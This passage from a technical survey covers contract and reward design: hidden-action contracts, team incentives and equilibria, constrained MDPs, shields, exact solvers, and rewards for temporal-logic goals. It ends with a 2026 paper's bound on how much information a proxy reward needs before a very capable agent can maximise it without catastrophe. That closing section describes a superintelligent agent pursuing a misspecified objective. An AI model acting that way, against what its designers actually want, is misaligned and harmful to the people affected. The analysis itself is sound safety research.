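The problem becomes easier if the agent is willing to take the designer's preferred action whenever doing so lowers its payoff by at most δ. Dütting and colleagues call this δ-incentive compatibility. For a fixed number of actions, they give an algorithm that finds a contract at least as profitable for the designer as the best ordinary contract, in time polynomial in the number of products and 1/δ. For any number of actions and a fixed δ, a linear contract gives the designer a constant fraction of the largest possible total gain. But when δ is tiny, about 3 × 10⁻⁷, it is still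 NP-hard to guarantee more than 40% of the best ordinary contract's profit.

Dütting and colleagues assume that the agent gives up a little of its own gain, but only to help the designer. They justify this partly by evidence that workers sometimes give their employers extra effort. Ben-Porat and colleagues' approximately optimal agent behaves in the same way, but a cautious designer would not assume that an agent will do so.

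### Combinations of actions

An agent may also have too many actions to list because it can combine them. In *Combinatorial Contracts*, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2021) study an agent that can take any subset S of n actions. The project succeeds with probability f(S), and success is worth 1 to the designer. The designer pays the agent α for success and nothing for failure, so the agent chooses the set S that maximises α · f(S) minus the total cost of its actions.

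The designer has only one number to choose, but a small change in α may lead the agent to a different set. The best α is always a critical value, the lowest payment at which the agent is willing to choose some new set. Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, gives an example with three actions that add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the probability of success and cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The agent takes each action once α reaches the action's cost divided by its contribution:

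| α | Actions taken | Probability of success | Designer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The designer should therefore set α to 0.5. When contributions simply add up like this, there are at most n critical values to compare.

Dütting and colleagues extend this method to a broader class of functions called gross substitutes. For these functions, when an increase in α changes the agent's set of actions, the agent either adds one action or replaces a cheaper action with a more expensive one. If the actions are ranked from 1 to n by cost, each such change raises the sum of the ranks in the set. This sum cannot exceed n(n + 1)/2, so with 20 actions there are at most 210 critical values, although there are about a million possible sets.

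Gross substitutes functions are a special case of submodular functions, in which each action adds less when the agent is already taking more of the others. Dütting and colleagues prove that finding the best contract is NP-hard for submodular functions in general. They reduce from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Feldman explains that only two values of α can be optimal in the reduction, but choosing between them requires predicting the agent's response, which is NP-hard.

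This hardness differs in kind from the hardness of forbidding actions in an MDP, where the agent's best policy was always easy to compute. If the agent cannot work out its best set either, it may not behave as the model assumes.

A designer who can find out the agent's best response to any proposed α can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in polynomial time. According to Feldman, *When Contracts Get Complex* (2024) proves that finding the exact optimum would still take exponentially many such queries. If the designer can only look up the success probability of one set at a time, no efficient algorithm guarantees any constant fraction of the optimum unless P = NP, a result Feldman attributes to *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023).

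*Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* (Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur, 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem with supermodular functions, in which actions reinforce one another. A higher payment never makes the agent drop an action, so there are again at most n critical values.

### Agents of unknown type

A designer may not know how skilled an agent is. Suppose half of all agents succeed with probability 0.8 if they work, as before, and the other half succeed with probability 0.5. Both kinds succeed with probability 0.2 if they are idle, and effort costs them 1. The skilled agents will work if they are paid 1.67 for a success, but the others need 3.33. If a success is worth 5 to the designer, the lower payment gives a higher average profit, 1.67 compared with 1.08. If a success is worth 10, the higher payment gives a higher average profit, 4.33 compared with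 4.17.

The designer has to decide which action each type should take. With 5 actions and 10 types, there are almost 10 million ways to do this, and each needs its own linear program. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) prove in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* that it is NP-hard to get within some constant factor of the best profit, even with five actions. This holds both for a single contract offered to everyone and for a menu of contracts from which each agent chooses. If the number of types is fixed, both problems can be solved in polynomial time.

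*Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) proves a stronger result for menus. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm guarantees any constant fraction of the best profit, even with a fixed number of actions and only four outcomes. With two outcomes, the problem can be solved efficiently.

Randomising helps here, as it does in automated mechanism design. In a randomised menu, the agent reports its type, and the designer draws a list of payments at random from a distribution for that type. The agent sees the payments and then chooses its action. Castiglioni and colleagues show how to find, in polynomial time, a randomised menu whose profit is as close as desired to the upper limit for such menus. There may be no best menu, because ever larger payments may keep increasing profit slightly. The payments in their construction can be exponentially large, so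 a real employer might be unable to promise them.

*A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (2024) reduces the general problem to one in which the agent's private information is a single number, so complicated private information is not the only source of the hardness.

### Choosing a team

With several agents, the designer must decide whose effort to pay for. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan began studying this problem in *Combinatorial Agency* (2006). *The Complexity of Contracts* notes that several of the main computational questions in their model are #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

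Feldman's survey describes a more general model from *Multi-Agent Contracts*, which Dütting, Ezra, Feldman and Kesselheim presented in 2023. Each agent i either works, at a cost of c_i, or does not. If the set S of agents works, the project succeeds with probability f(S). The designer sees only whether it succeeds. To make everyone in S willing to work when the others do, the designer must pay agent i, for success, at least

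α_i = c_i / (f(S) − f(S without i)).

The denominator is the agent's contribution. The smaller it is, the more tempted the agent is to rely on the others, and the more the designer has to pay. In one of Feldman's examples, two agents can each work at a cost of 0.25. The project succeeds with probability 0.5 if one works and 0.75 if both do. The designer can hire one agent for a payment of 0.5 and expect a profit of 0.25. To hire both, it would have to pay each agent 1, or 2 in total, for a success worth only 1.

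Finding the best team is NP-hard even if contributions simply add up. In that case, the payment each agent needs does not depend on the others, but another agent's payment reduces what the designer keeps from everyone's work. The value of hiring one agent therefore depends on who else is on the team. Feldman compares teams with a single agent who can combine actions:

| How efforts combine | One agent, many actions | Many agents, each working or not |
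|---|---|---|
| Additive | Polynomial time | NP-hard, but the designer can get as close as it likes |
| Submodular | NP-hard; no constant-factor guarantee without best-response queries | A constant fraction of the optimum, but not arbitrarily close |
| Supermodular | Polynomial time | No constant-factor guarantee |

(The negative results for approximation assume that P ≠ NP or limit how many questions an algorithm may ask about f.)

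The supermodular case is easy with a single agent, who needs only one payment, but very hard with a team, because the designer must choose among exponentially many sets of people. The constants in the submodular case are far from practical. One step in Feldman's outline of the proof loses a factor of 128.

These results assume that the agents play the equilibrium the designer wants. The formula for α_i ensures that everyone is willing to work if the others do, but there may be another equilibrium in which they do not.

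### Ruling out the equilibrium in which nobody works

Suppose two workers can each make an effort at a cost of 1. Their project succeeds with probability 0.2 if neither works, 0.4 if one does and 0.8 if both do. Each receives a bonus if it succeeds. If the other works, a worker is willing to work for a bonus b when 0.8b − 1 ≥ 0.4b, so b must be at least 2.5. With bonuses of exactly 2.5, the workers' expected gains are:

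| | Worker 2 works | Worker 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 works | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Worker 1 shirks | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

It is an equilibrium for both to work, but also for both to shirk, since a worker who works alone gets 0 instead of 0.5. Raising both bonuses to 3 makes working strictly better than shirking when the other worker works, but does not remove the equilibrium in which both shirk.

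If one worker shirks, the other is willing to work only if 0.4b − 1 ≥ 0.2b, which requires a bonus of at least 5. The designer can offer worker 1 slightly more than 5, so that working is best whatever worker 2 does. Worker 2 can then count on worker 1's effort and will work for slightly more than 2.5. Both workers work in the only equilibrium, and the bonuses total just over 7.5. Equal bonuses would have to exceed 5 each, because otherwise both workers might shirk.

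Winter (2003) showed in *Incentives and Discrimination* that identical workers may need unequal pay. If each extra worker contributes more than the last, the cheapest scheme that makes everyone work in every equilibrium gives each worker a different bonus. The designer pays one worker enough to work whatever the others do, a second enough to work if the first does, and so on. This is an example of strong implementation, but it needs no extra messages.

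Pay can differ greatly even when workers are almost identical. In lecture slides with the same title, Winter (2024) considers three workers whose effort costs 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. A worker who shirks still completes their task half the time, and the project succeeds only if all three tasks do. The best bonuses are about 8, 4 and 2 times the cost of effort, and the worker with the lowest cost gets the largest multiple because this keeps total pay lowest. The best scheme in this model is easy to find, since the designer only needs to sort the workers by cost.

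Equal bonuses just over 2.5 are enough in the two-worker example if the workers can agree to change their behaviour together, since both gain by leaving the bad equilibrium. The designer can also save money by having them work in turn. If worker 2 sees whether worker 1 has worked, and has a bonus of slightly more than 2.5, worker 2 will work only if worker 1 does. Worker 1 then chooses between a success probability of 0.8 and one of 0.2, so a bonus just over 1.67 is enough. The total of the two bonuses falls from 7.5 to about 4.2.

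*Anonymous Contracts* (2026) reports that when a designer chooses which agents to hire but must pay everyone hired the same amount, the designer's profit can fall short of the optimum by a factor that grows roughly as log n/log log n, where n is the number of agents.

### Guarantees for every equilibrium

The bad equilibrium exists because each worker's effort matters more when the other works. With diminishing returns, a worker gains more from working when the other shirks. If the success probabilities were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, both workers would need bonuses of 5 to work together. A worker whose colleague shirked would then gain 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1 by working, so both shirking would not be an equilibrium.

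*Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for submodular rewards, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a contract under which every equilibrium earns the designer at least a constant fraction of the highest profit possible in any equilibrium of any contract. When each agent can take several actions, the algorithm also needs an oracle that returns the best set of actions at given prices.

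The result covers coarse-correlated equilibria, a very broad class. In these equilibria, the agents' actions may be random and coordinated, but no agent expects to gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action instead. This matters for agents that learn by trial and error, because common learning methods lead to behaviour of this kind.

The method starts with a contract that has one good equilibrium and rescales the agents' shares of the reward. No such guarantee is possible for the somewhat larger class XOS, in which f is the maximum of several additive functions. With XOS functions, an agent's contribution may shrink when others stop working, so a bad equilibrium can persist.

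The guarantee concerns the designer's profit, so it would not satisfy a designer who wants to rule out particular actions, because an equilibrium with a reasonable profit could still include some of them. The guarantee also does not cover Winter's case, in which the workers' efforts reinforce one another.

Other recent work treats multiple equilibria differently:

- *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) points out that even a contract meant to motivate one agent may have equilibria in which others also act.
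- *Multi-Agent Contract Design beyond Binary Actions* (2024) shows that an almost optimal contract can be found in polynomial time if the designer may randomise, but this does not make every equilibrium good.
- *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) trains a neural network to design contracts, and assumes that the agents always settle on one particular equilibrium.
- *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) considers a designer who plans for the worst equilibrium and does not know all the agents' actions. The best contract in the worst case cannot be linear, and it cannot pay each agent only for their own results. With a single agent, by contrast, Carroll showed that a linear contract was best.

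### Contracts over time

Several recent papers combine hidden actions with MDPs. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the designer offers a contract in each state, and the outcome of the agent's action determines the payment and the next state. If every outcome reveals the action, the model becomes similar to Ben-Porat and colleagues' model of bonuses for observable actions. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) studies a designer who sees only the next state. In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), however, the designer sees the action.

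Payments in different states interact differently when the designer cannot see the agent's actions. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' model, where the designer sees the actions, the cheapest bonuses gave the agent no net gain, so they did not affect its earlier choices. When actions are hidden, payments usually more than compensate the agent for its effort, and the prospect of this extra income changes its earlier choices.

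Suppose the agent in the first example gets a second, identical job only if it succeeds at the first. The designer must pay 1.67 for success at the second job, which leaves the agent with an expected gain of 0.33 after the cost of effort. Success at the first job is therefore worth 0.33 to the agent before any payment for it, so the designer needs to pay only 1.33 for it instead of 1.67.

This interaction does not by itself make the problem hard. If the number of steps is fixed and the designer always offers the contract that is best from that point on, the designer can work backwards from the last step. In each state, it solves one linear program per action, counting the agent's future gains as part of each outcome's value. But the designer has to know what the agent expects to happen later. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies the case where the designer and the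 agent disagree about the transition probabilities, so the designer has to infer the agent's beliefs before it can choose suitable payments.

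## Restricting actions, exact solvers and approximate guarantees

Most of the hardness results so far apply to a designer who can only change the agent's rewards. A designer who controls the agent's available actions can remove the forbidden ones instead, which is usually much easier. Designers without that control can still solve small problems exactly or accept a weaker guarantee.

### Removing the forbidden actions

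Suppose an engineer can edit the list of commands a robot accepts. The engineer deletes the forbidden actions, prunes dead ends as in the basic problem, and lets the robot maximise its original reward with the remaining actions. This is an ordinary planning problem, which linear programming solves in polynomial time.

In Banihashem and colleagues' setting, the problem is hard because the designer must make allowed actions better for the agent than forbidden ones. Removing the forbidden actions removes this requirement. Margins and tie-breaking no longer matter either, since even a careless agent cannot take a removed action.

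Some actions are acceptable in moderation. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, describe the constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises its expected reward subject to limits on other expected totals, such as fuel or damage. Let c(s, a) be the cost of an action, d the limit, and x(s, a) the share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. If costs and rewards have the same discount factor, the best policy comes from this linear program:

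maximise Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a)

subject to Σ_a x(s′, a) = (1 − γ)σ(s′) + γ Σ x(s, a) · P(s, a, s′) for every state s′,

Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ d, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The limit adds only one inequality to the program for an ordinary MDP. In each state it visits, the agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to x(s, a).

*Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) points out that the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose a robot meets the three tasks from the knapsack example one after another, with costs of 6, 5 and 5 and values of 9, 7 and 6, and its expected total cost may not exceed 10. The best policy always does task 1 and does task 2 with probability 0.8, for an expected cost of 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 and an expected value of 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 14.6. The best deterministic policy does tasks 2 and 3, for a value of 13.

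With a single limit, the agent never needs to randomise in more than one state. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) includes a small navigation problem where the robot randomises in only one cell and each linear program takes about 0.002 seconds.

However, the randomising robot in the example respects the limit of 10 only on average, since in four runs out of five it does both tasks, at a cost of 11. A designer might instead require that the total never exceed 10 at any moment of any run, but then planning requires solving the knapsack problem. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that planning under such a limit is NP-complete even with one state and two actions. With two limits, finding any policy that respects both is NP-hard. For a single limit, McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning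 in Polynomial Time*, gives an efficient algorithm that gets as close to the best deterministic policy as desired. None of this hardness comes from incentives, since the robot does whatever the designer programs it to do.

### Shielding

A designer who cannot edit the agent may still control which of its actions take effect. A shield checks each action beforehand and replaces any that is not allowed in the current state with one that is. In a variant called action masking, the agent chooses from only the allowed actions. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a shield as operating both during and after training, so the agent need not make dangerous mistakes in order to learn from them.

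*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes two guarantees of the classical shield, which allows an action only if the agent can still avoid every bad state with certainty afterwards. An agent behind the shield never reaches a bad state, and the shield never interferes with an agent that was already safe. Both guarantees hold for every policy, so the designer does not need to know the agent's goals or how well it plans.

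The designer needs a model of the environment to build the shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the expertise and effort this takes have kept shields out of most reinforcement learning work. It offers software and ready-made models for small grid worlds to make this easier. The shield must also recognise a bad action when the agent attempts it.

Many designers in the earlier examples cannot use a shield and have to rely on incentives. A navigation app does not control its drivers' cars, and a network defender does not control the attacker. An employer who sees only results cannot block an employee's decision to fake the work.

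### Shields that allow some risk

If every useful action carries a tiny risk, a classical shield blocks almost everything. The designer may instead accept a small probability of reaching a bad state, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can then keep both guarantees in general.

Their proof uses an example like this. An agent enters room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. In each room it can take a safe action or a risky one that always leads to a bad state, and the designer allows at most a 50% chance of reaching a bad state. An agent that takes the risky action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, whichever room it is. A shield that never interferes with an agent within the limit must therefore allow the risky action in both rooms. But then it also allows an agent to take the risky action in both, and that agent always reaches a bad state. The shield cannot prevent this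 because it observes only the room the agent is in, while the limit also depends on what the agent would have done in the other room.

The designer must divide the allowed risk between the rooms in advance. The shield might allow the risky action only in room 1, or with a probability of up to 0.5 in each room. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. They build towards such a shield by adding behaviour the agent has tried, as long as the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit.

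The shield must make these additions between runs. If it updated itself during a run, it would allow the risky action in room 1 or room 2, whichever the run reached, so an agent that was risky in both rooms would always get through. Heck and colleagues also note that earlier work on permissive policies has to solve an NP-hard problem to maximise an overall score for how much freedom the agent keeps.

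### Solving the hard problems exactly

A designer who has to use incentives can still find the exact optimum with a solver if the problem is small enough. Reward design is a bi-level problem, and *Improving Directions in Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization* (2025) notes that general linear bi-level problems are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when both the upper and lower problems may have integer variables.

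An agent in an MDP is easier because its planning problem is an ordinary linear program. A policy is optimal exactly when, for every state and action, either the agent never takes that action in that state or the action is as good as the best one there. Encoding each such choice as a 0-1 variable turns the two levels into a single mixed integer program, like the one Zhang and Parkes used. With 36 states and four actions, there are 144 of these variables.

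The usual way to write the choices as linear inequalities uses a large constant, M, to relax any inequality that should not apply. If M is too small, the program may exclude the optimum. Brown, Sinha and Schaefer (2023), in *Markov Decision Process Design*, report that no efficient general method can find a correct M unless P = NP. Discounted MDPs have simple bounds, such as 1/(1 − γ) for the total discounted number of visits to a state. But in preliminary tests with such bounds, the mixed integer program performed worse than specialised bi-level software.

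Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, use a mixed integer program to design incentives when the designer does not know which of several types of agent it faces. The designer wants to lead the agent to a target state at the lowest worst-case cost, and the agent considers only its immediate reward. The problem is PSPACE-hard if the incentives may depend on everything the agent has done so far, and NP-complete if they are fixed for each state.

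In the first test, a retailer wants to sell four products to one of three types of customer. In the second, a ride-sharing company wants to bring a driver across Austin, Texas. The table compares these tests with two other exact methods for reward design.

| Work | Problem | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Parkes | 20 states, five actions | Four to seven minutes |
| Savas and colleagues, retailer | 16 states, three types, 112 binary variables | 0.4 seconds |
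| Savas and colleagues, driver | 54 states, three types, 937 binary variables | Out of memory after six hours |
| Wu and colleagues, small grid | 36 states | 0.2 to 354 seconds per step |
| Wu and colleagues, large grid | 100 states | 1.9 to 85 seconds per step |

Wu and colleagues' method usually takes 10 to 20 steps, each testing whether a proposed safety margin is achievable. The slowest step was on the smaller grid, so the number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. Steps took longest when the proposed margin was slightly too large to achieve.

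For the driver, Savas and colleagues switched to a method that only looks for a local optimum. It took 1,543 seconds and found incentives that cost at most 1.52 times the minimum.

An exact optimum can still be fragile. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a standard solver and their own method both found decoys that gave the defender a payoff of 0.655. When the attacker resolved near-ties against the defender, the standard solution's payoff fell to 0.248, while their solution, which included a margin, stayed at 0.655.

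### Larger problems and imperfect agents

Recent work on larger problems uses gradients to adjust the rewards in small steps towards a better response from the agent. This is difficult with a perfect optimiser, whose behaviour can jump when the rewards barely change. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) therefore studies an entropy-regularised agent, which also receives a bonus for keeping its choices random, so its behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards.

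The designer can no longer be sure of finding the best rewards, because a gradient method may stop at rewards that no small change can improve, even if much better ones exist. Rewards also can't rule out a forbidden action, only make it rarer, because the agent takes every available action with nonzero probability. If a forbidden action is worth 1 less than the only alternative and the weight on randomness is 0.1, the agent still takes it about once in 22,000 visits.

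If the designer can delete the forbidden actions, doing so would rule out the unwanted behaviour, but it would also add constraints to the agent's own optimization problem. According to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), most analyses of bi-level reinforcement learning assume an agent without such constraints.

A designer who accepts occasional mistakes can still have a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues bound the loss when an entropy-regularised agent faces rewards designed with a margin for a perfect one. The designer keeps at least a fraction

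1 − 2τ · ln|A| / (b(1 − γ))

of its best payoff, where τ is the weight on randomness and b is the gap between the agent's best score and its best score under a suboptimal deterministic policy. For τ = 0.001, four actions, b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this is about 94%. The bound assumes that costly mistakes are much rarer than cheap ones. It does not cover an agent that reliably settles on a bad policy that is almost optimal.

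### Rewards in only a few states

A designer may want a reward function that people can read and check. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) starts from a task that gives a reward only at the goal, which can make learning very slow. The new reward function should help the agent learn faster while being nonzero in only a few additional states. Every policy that is optimal under the new rewards must also be optimal under the original ones.

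One measure of how helpful rewards are is how clearly the right action stands out to an agent that looks only a few steps ahead. For a given set of rewarded states, finding the most helpful rewards is a concave optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. Choosing the states is the difficult part. In a test with 49 states, there are about 1.7 million ways to choose five states in addition to the goal.

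Their algorithm adds one state at a time, always choosing the one that helps most, so it solves only 230 of these concave problems. They prove that a slightly modified objective reaches a certain fraction of its optimum, but only under technical conditions on how the objective changes with the rewards.

In the test, an agent has to find its way through four rooms. Devidze and colleagues first chose five states by hand and gave a reward of 1 for each right action there and −1 for each wrong one. The agent learned a suboptimal policy. When they kept the five states but let their algorithm choose the rewards, the agent learned the task well. It did about as well with three states that the algorithm chose.

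This method needs the full model of the task and its optimal policies in advance. It avoids the main difficulty of forbidding actions at minimum cost, because the original rewards already make exactly the right policies optimal. The designer only has to preserve that property while making the rewards more useful.

### Restrictions that make the problem smaller

Trees, deterministic environments and actions that do not affect transitions all made reward design easier, just as randomising made mechanism design easier. Savas and colleagues add a condition on the agent's possible types. Suppose two actions lead to the target. Type A needs a payment of 5 for the first and 2 for the second, while type B needs 2 for the first and 5 for the second. The designer can offer slightly more than 2 for each action, and each type will take the one for which it needs the lower payment. The general problem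 is hard because the designer has to find such combinations.

If one type needs at least as large an incentive as every other type for every action in every state, the designer can plan for that type alone. Savas and colleagues prove that this gives the lowest worst-case cost and that linear programming can find the incentives. Without such a type, the designer can still quickly find incentives that work by paying enough for whichever type needs the most at each step, but this may cost more than necessary. In the example, it would cost 5 instead of 2.

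A parameterised algorithm's running time grows exponentially only in some quantity that may be small in practice. For instance, Gan and colleagues' search over sets of responses is fast when the follower has few actions. Nobody seems to have published such an algorithm for forbidding actions at minimum cost, but a simple one works if few states have more than one allowed action. The designer can try every combination of allowed actions as a target policy and compute the cost of forcing each one. With two allowed actions in each of 10 such states, there are 1,024 targets, which would take about 17 minutes at one second each. With 30 such states, it would take about 34 years. Even when the search is fast, forcing a single policy may cost more than only forbidding actions.

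## Unknown environments and goals that are hard to state

Nearly every algorithm described so far needs a model of the environment and an explicit description of acceptable behaviour. Designers often lack one or both. Faster computers would remove some of the resulting obstacles and more information would remove others, but some would remain even with both.

A list of forbidden actions can still work in an unknown environment. If every state has at least one allowed action, the usual reward of 1 for each allowed action and 0 for each forbidden one makes every optimal policy admissible, whatever the transition probabilities are. But if the agent is only ε-optimal, the reward must be larger when the agent rarely visits a state where it might misbehave. Without a lower bound on the transition probabilities, such visits could be arbitrarily rare, so no fixed reward is certain to be large enough.

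### Forbidding results instead of actions

A designer who doesn't know where actions lead may only be able to say which states are good or bad. A safety goal requires the agent never to enter a bad state, and a reachability goal requires it to eventually enter a good one. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) ask whether a designer can turn such goals into rewards without knowing the transition probabilities. The rewards must ensure that, whatever those probabilities are, a policy that maximises the reward also maximises the chance of meeting the goal.

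Discounted rewards cannot guarantee that an optimal agent maximises its probability of reaching a goal. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Route A reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise never does. Route B leads to a waiting room, which the agent leaves for the goal with probability 0.01 at each step. Route B reaches the goal eventually with probability 1, but its expected discounted reward is only about 0.08, compared with 0.9 for route A.

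Raising γ to 0.999 solves this case, because route B is then worth 0.91. But if the chance of leaving the waiting room is 0.001, route B's value falls to 0.50. The designer has to choose γ before knowing this chance, so there is always some environment in which the choice fails. Alur and colleagues prove that this remains true even if the reward can depend on the agent's entire history.

Long-run average rewards avoid the problem. The designer can give a reward of 0 at every step until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards. The expected average reward equals the probability of reaching the goal. For a safety goal, the designer gives a reward of 1 at every step until the agent first enters a bad state, and 0 afterwards.

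*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) extends this to every goal that linear temporal logic can express, using reward machines with finite memory. For example, suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. No reward function without memory can capture this goal through its long-run average, even if the designer knows the environment perfectly. A car that visits once and a car that never visits can behave identically from some point on, so they have the same average. A reward machine can distinguish them by recording whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more.

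### Learning which actions are safe

Even when a reward expresses a safety goal correctly, there may be no limit on how long the agent needs to learn it. Suppose a robot must choose one of two rooms to stay in forever. One is safe, and the floor of the other collapses with probability δ at each step. The robot has to choose the safe room, because the other floor will eventually collapse however small δ is. But if δ is one in a million, the robot could test the dangerous room for 100,000 steps and still have a 90% chance of seeing no collapse.

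Alur and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no learning algorithm, even with unlimited computing power, can guarantee a limit on its number of bad policies that depends only on the size of the environment and the desired accuracy and confidence. The number of observations needed also depends on δ, which the robot does not know.

Learning algorithms do have such guarantees for discounted rewards, but only because discounting makes distant disasters almost irrelevant. If the robot earns 1 per step until the floor collapses, and γ = 0.99, choosing the dangerous room lowers its score by only about 0.01%, so both rooms are nearly optimal. Alur and colleagues prove a general version of this problem for translations that use a limited number of real steps per step of the translated task. No such translation can turn every safety goal into a discounted reward and ensure that a score close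 enough to the best always means a nearly optimal chance of staying safe.

Extra knowledge can restore a guarantee. If the robot knows that every possible event has a probability of at least 0.001, it can test a room for 10,000 steps. This test would miss a dangerous floor only about once in 22,000 tries. Knowing which transitions are possible also helps, as does a deadline. Alur and colleagues cite a result by Yang, Littman and Carbin that a goal in linear temporal logic has such a guarantee exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the agent has met it. For other goals, the algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* eventually approaches an optimal policy, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

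### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

An incentive works as intended only if the agent can find the behaviour that the incentive rewards. Suppose the agent has a list of possible environments, with a probability for each, and can recover from every mistake. It can then do nearly as well as possible in the long run with a simple method called posterior sampling. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then updates its beliefs. However, if some mistakes cannot be undone, this method is likely to lead the agent into one of these traps.

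Traps make planning NP-hard even if every environment is deterministic. This follows from a short reduction from 3-SAT. The agent passes through one state for each variable and chooses "true" or "false" in each. There is one possible environment for each clause, and all of them are equally likely. In the environment for "x or y or z", choosing "true" for any of these three variables takes the agent straight to the goal. Every other choice takes it to the next variable, or into a trap if there are no variables left.

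The agent's chance of reaching the goal is the proportion of clauses that its choices satisfy, so finding the best plan means satisfying as many clauses as possible. It is NP-hard even to tell whether the best plan always succeeds or succeeds only slightly more than seven-eighths of the time. Without the trap, the problem would be trivial, because the agent could choose "true" for every variable and, if that failed, start again and choose "false" for every variable. In every environment, one of these attempts would work.

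A designer who assumes the agent will respond optimally may therefore be relying on behaviour that the agent cannot find in practice. The same difficulty arose in contracts for combinations of actions, where finding the best set of actions could be NP-hard for the agent.

### How much information a safe objective needs

A designer may also be unable to write down the goal completely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy reward must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. The true reward r\* and the proxy r̂ are both "consequentialist", meaning that they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brings it about. The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

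Marklund and colleagues measure the information in the proxy by its mutual information with the true reward, I(r\*; r̂). This is the average number of bits by which learning the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. For example, if the designer builds the proxy entirely from a person's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the mutual information is at most 1,000 bits.

They define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

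- V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward.
- V̄ is the best expected true reward when a capable agent maximises a reward function chosen without any such information. The standard deviation of the true reward in this case is σ̄.

Performance is catastrophic if the expected true reward is below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

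Marklund and colleagues compare two robots to explain why V₀ might be much higher than V̄. One has an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there harmlessly. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random function of its camera images, so it would rearrange the world to produce whichever images score highest.

The simplest model assumes that most policies are safe but most outcomes are not. Suppose 90% of policies are safe, but only one outcome in 1,000 is. An agent that picks a policy at random is safe 90% of the time. An agent that maximises an unrelated reward function picks the attainable outcome with the highest score. This amounts to choosing an outcome at random, so it is safe only once in 1,000 times. The theorem does not show that most policies are safe in the real world.

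The main theorem has two conditions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, and they must also be independent of what the agent is able to bring about. Let p be the probability, averaged over possible environments, that an agent can achieve a particular outcome if it tries, for whichever outcome makes this probability highest. Avoiding catastrophe then requires

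I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · [V† · log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) · log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))],

where q = V̄ + σ̄/2. If V† = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. In the simplest version of the proof, the outcomes fall into 1/p groups, and only one group, chosen at random, is attainable. The outcome that the proxy ranks highest within a group therefore has to be safe for most of the groups. Ensuring this for one group does not help with any other, so the required information adds up across the groups.

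The result is strong largely because of its independence assumption, under which learning that one disaster is bad reveals nothing about any other, however similar. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories and all outcomes in a category have the same true reward. In this version, p is the agent's chance of reaching the most attainable category.

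This change can make the bound very small. In their example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and doing nothing leaves the grid as good as it was. If "the agent did nothing" is a category, the agent can always reach it, so p is 1 and the bound falls to 4 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would stay small in practice, but in their calculation they assume that an agent can bring about either every outcome in a category or none of them, which is implausible for broad categories.

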